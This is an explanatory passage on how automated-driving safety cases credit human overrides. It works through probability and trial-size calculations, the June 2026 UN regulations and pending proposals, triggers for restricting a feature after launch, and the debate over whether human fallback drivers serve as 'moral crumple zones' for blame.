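Suppose that trials of the cyclist scenario gave these results. The driver notices in 90% of cases, decides to brake in 95% of the cases in which she notices, and brakes early enough in 90% of the cases in which she decides to. The brakes then respond in 99.9% of cases. The whole override succeeds with probability:

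0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.769

The driver prevents only 77% of the collisions, even though no single step looks bad. The override therefore cuts harm by a factor of about 4.3 (1/0.231). The company's claim that drivers prevent nine in ten collisions is false, and under ISO 26262 a malfunction with the same effect would belong in controllability class C3.

Each probability has to be conditional on the step before it. A company that took the noticing rate from one study and the braking times from another could easily overestimate how often drivers brake in time, because drivers who notice late have less time left. In a study of people who were told to watch the road, nearly everyone would brake early enough.

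The calculation also shows where to spend money. Perfect brakes would leave the result at 77%, while increasing the noticing rate from 90% to 98%, perhaps with a better driver-monitoring camera, would raise it to 84% and the reduction in harm to about sixfold. Each of the three human steps would have to succeed nearly 97% of the time for the result to reach 90%.

An untested assumption about people can undermine a safety case far more than a slightly optimistic one. Suppose a company assumes that human override cuts harm tenfold, but the person catches only 13.6% of the dangerous cases, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. Then 86.4% of the harm remains instead of 10%, which is a 1.16-fold cut and more than eight times the harm the company claimed would remain. The 13.6% comes from people approving software commands, so it can't be used to estimate how drivers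 perform, but a company that has never measured its own users can't rule out a similar figure.

Two further effects make the driver look less useful. First, some conditions impair both the system and the driver. For example, low sun, fog or a dirty windscreen can hide a cyclist from both the camera and the driver. Second, drivers override when nothing is wrong, and a sudden needless stop may cause the car behind to hit them.

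Suppose a fleet of automated cars would have 100 collisions over some distance if drivers never intervened. In 5 of these, low sun blinds the driver as well as the system, and in the other 95 the driver prevents the collision 77% of the time. Over the same distance, drivers brake needlessly 5,000 times, and one in 500 of these interventions causes a rear-end collision.

| What the calculation includes | Collisions | Reduction |
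|---|---|---|
| No driver | 100 | none |
| A driver who succeeds 77% of the time | 23 | 4.3-fold |
| The 5 cases in which the sun blinds both | 27 | 3.7-fold |
| The 10 collisions from needless braking | 37 | 2.7-fold |

The table counts every collision equally, but a real safety case should weight them by severity, since a knock to the rear bumper is usually much less serious than hitting a cyclist. The five cases of low sun also limit the reduction to twentyfold, even if drivers were perfect in all other cases and never braked needlessly. Training drivers won't raise that limit, but a radar that works regardless of the light might.

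### How many trials it takes

A company can test its claim about drivers by putting people in the dangerous situation on a test track or in a simulator and counting failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the company needs enough trials that a 10% failure rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time:

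0.9^*n* < 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the company needs at least 29 trials with no failures. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299. If one participant fails, the company needs 46 trials in total for the first claim and 473 for the second. It has to decide before the study whether it will allow a failure.

The guidance in ISO 26262 describes a test with 20 valid runs, all successful, as suitable support for class C2, although by its own account this demonstrates controllability of only about 85%. A design that one driver in ten can't handle would pass such a test 12% of the time. For class C1, according to the guidance, a test may need too many people to be practical, so engineers have to rely on judgement. This is a concern because C1 assumes the most driver ability but tends to have the least direct evidence.

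A larger study protects the company as well as the public, because a good design can fail a small test. If drivers fail only 5% of the time, half the rate the claim allows, there is still a 77% chance of at least one failure in 29 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Ten runs by each of three drivers are not 30 independent trials, because they come from only three people. A driver can be surprised by the same missing brake response only once, so 299 surprise trials require about 299 participants. These participants should resemble the people who will buy the car, including those who are older, tired or overconfident.

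### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Safety cases of this kind are now part of international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and the parallel UN Regulation 185, which cover automated driving at levels 3 to 5.

There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties. The technical requirements are the same, as AUTOCRYPT explains. Under Regulation 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries recognise the approval. The global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

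Regulation 185 is not in force yet. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The global regulation works through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't. China has its own mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. It also requires the car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if a level 3 user fails to take over.

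The rules require safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a WP.29 session in March 2026 at which a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they do not rely mainly on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The first is a safety management system, the audited set of processes by which a company finds and controls risks from the first design until the last car is retired. The company must also write a safety case for each automated feature, setting out claims, arguments and evidence, and have it independently reviewed. The approving authority then assesses the case and may run its own tests. Finally, the company monitors its cars in service. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, it must report critical events promptly, send short-term reports on significant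 events and report periodically on wider trends.

Amendments from June 2026 require the safety case to describe how a feature responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists four possible responses: fallback, redundancy, a mix of different systems, or removal of some automated functions. A company that relies on a human as the fallback must therefore say so in the safety case, where an assessor can question it.

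The main weakness is that nobody has defined how good a competent and careful driver is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the global regulation but complained that the standard has no objective measure. It also objected that companies must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough. Consumer Reports agreed that regulators need to clarify how they will measure equivalence with a human driver. Regulators should take this complaint seriously because the industry and its consumer critics share it.

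The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports disagree about who should check the safety case. The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation, because outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets. It also argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". For claims about human overrides, Consumer Reports has the better argument. An internal reviewer may know the software well, but a company can easily get a good result from a takeover trial by choosing twenty friendly participants, and an outsider has less reason to overlook this.

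### Users and fallback in the new rules

The rules distinguish between automated features that may rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not rely on a user for any response, even if people are in the car (ADSF-2). In both cases, the car must be able to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the rules' term for a safe state after something has gone wrong.

Suppose the fallback user takes over successfully in 77% of cases, and the car stops itself safely in 95% of the rest. Harm then occurs in 1.2% of cases, an 86-fold reduction, compared with 4.3-fold for the user alone. The 86-fold figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. A blocked sensor that triggered the transition demand could also prevent the car from finding a safe place to stop.

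An ADSF-1 car must keep checking that its user is available, which includes being awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the principle but notes that the rules don't define either term clearly, and that glasses and poor light can interfere with the cameras. Before the user gets control, they must also be "suitably engaged", with their eyes on the relevant area, but a person can meet that test while half asleep.

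Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed to close several such gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulators' documents, their proposals from autumn 2026 include the following changes:

- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded properly to the handover.
- The car would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe.
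- If the user still wasn't engaged when time ran out, the car would end the handover and go to a mitigated risk condition.
- The start of the handover would have a clear definition, and an early warning to get ready would not count as the start.

The last change matters because takeover times can't be compared if companies start timing at different moments. Together, the proposals would let an assessor check the steps in the driver's part of the argument. They are still only proposals. The group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

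The same countries want to clarify that an ADSF-2 car doesn't have to start switching off automated driving whenever a user requests it. It would do so only if it assessed the user as available to drive. This is sensible when a back-seat passenger presses the wrong button, but a driver whom the camera wrongly classifies as absent would be unable to take over, so the safety case needs evidence about that error too.

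What counts as a safe stop also remains unclear. Companies must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International points out that this duty doesn't cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops across the path of an ambulance could therefore count as a success under this reporting duty. Canada has proposed listing possible resting positions, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. That would help a company admit in its safety case that stopping in a lane is sometimes the best its car can do.

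Guidance on testing is similarly loose. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records two proposals the European Commission made during the spring 2026 drafting. In the first, the Commission says that test participants should reflect the people who will use the system, not only engineers, and encourages companies to explain how they chose the number of participants. The second, on whether a company has tested the fallback response sufficiently, removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. An authority can still insist on user numbers and statistical methods, and should reject a claim of 99% success based on 30 trials.

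The guidance document is still a draft that WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

### When the records contradict the case

A safety case describes what the company expected before launch, while override records show what happened afterwards. The company should therefore state in advance which override records it would treat as grounds for restricting the system.

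Suppose the company claimed that drivers fail in no more than 10% of cases in which the car misses a cyclist. In the first six months, reviewers find 60 such cases in random samples of driving. If the claim is right, about 6 of them should show a late or missing reaction. There is only about a 3% chance of 11 or more, so 11 is a reasonable trigger. Suppose the reviewers find 14, a result with about a 1 in 500 chance under the original claim. The company should then stop crediting drivers with a tenfold reduction.

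The reviewers can't take the 60 cases from the override log because it leaves out the drivers who did nothing. Consumer Reports similarly argues that crash counts are of little use without the distance driven. It wants companies to report whether the car had issued a transition demand, begun to bring itself to a safe state or received remote help. Those details would show which part of the safety case an incident undermines.

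For some claims, one event is enough. The following table gives examples of triggers that a company could adopt for the cyclist branch.

| Event | Part of the case it undermines | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The brake pedal fails to override the system once | The mechanism | Switch the feature off in every car with the same software |
| Reviewers find 11 late or missing reactions in 60 cases | Noticing and acting in time | Lower the maximum speed, or block the feature on roads with cyclists |
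| An update changes how the car follows cyclists | All trials of the earlier version | Hold back the update until the company has repeated the trials |
| Overrides fall by a third while gaps to cyclists shrink | The claim that drivers are watching | Allow no new roads until reviewers have checked a sample |

In spring 2026, SAE International proposed guidance under which companies would use the frequency and severity of a performance problem to judge whether it is an unreasonable risk. That suits a car that sometimes brakes too late, but someone else may die if a company waits for a pattern before acting on a failed brake override.

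Companies can also use measurements that warn of crashes in advance. Research presented by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A rise in dangerously short gaps is therefore a good reason to examine a fleet more closely, though it can't show whether the drivers or the software caused it.

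The fault behind an override may become harder to find. Japan has pointed out that some cars now use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to trace why the car did something or to reproduce the behavior. An override shows when the driver lost confidence in such a car, but not which part of the network went wrong. The company may then have to restrict the feature before it understands the fault.

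The law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN framework doesn't allow automated driving to rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. The company can still use override data to retrain the driving policy, but the new policy then needs its own evidence. This rule is sound, because trials of earlier software would prove little about a car that had since changed its own policy.

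### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think a human fallback protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who serves as the fallback a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

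The fatal crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The operator deserved some of the blame for looking at a phone, but Uber had made the job much harder.

Regulators can build the same problem into their rules. The introduction to UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, says that level 2 cars may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules. It adds that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate" for this and that the driver remains responsible. The next paragraph warns that drivers may rely on the system too much, in which case they might not compensate for what it can't do.

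The opposite view is that people do prevent harm, so removing them would make some systems more dangerous. In the cyclist example, an override that succeeds 77% of the time still prevents most of the collisions. The Lion Air crew that used the cutout switches saved everyone on board, and drivers on ordinary roads often brake for vehicles that their cars have missed. People may also stop watching a system once they are no longer responsible for it.

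Both views can be right, because whether a person can prevent harm is a separate question from whether they deserve blame for failing to. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 Tesla crash to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator, and one third to Tesla. A driver can be careless and the design still unsafe, because any company that sells enough cars knows that some drivers will drop their phones.

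The better test is whether the company can show that ordinary people succeed at the task it gives them. If 29 surprised drivers out of 29 braked in time, it is fair to rely on the driver and to hold an inattentive one responsible. But the driver is not a safeguard if half of them failed despite watching the road, even if the owner's manual contains a warning.

Laws can also move responsibility to whoever controls the car. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while an automated system is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach. Once it is fully in force, the person in charge of an approved self-driving car will not face prosecution for how the car drives itself, unless they ignore a transition demand for too long.

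To use such a protection, people must be able to prove that the system was on. Draft guidance for the UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make the record of when a feature was activated and deactivated available on the car's display. Drivers would not have to depend on the manufacturer for evidence against it, although data-protection rules may limit their access to the exact times.

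Safety cases could also provide such evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, fears that American courts would force companies to hand over their safety cases, and it wants to prevent lawyers from using internal safety analyses as admissions of fault. This concern is reasonable because engineers who expect lawyers to quote their doubts in court may stop writing them down, just as a nurse who fears punishment gives a bland reason for overriding an alert. But a company that won approval by counting on drivers to prevent collisions should have to disclose at least that claim and the trials behind it. For example, if its trials showed that drivers prevent 77% of collisions with cyclists, the company knew before the first sale that drivers would not prevent the other 23%.
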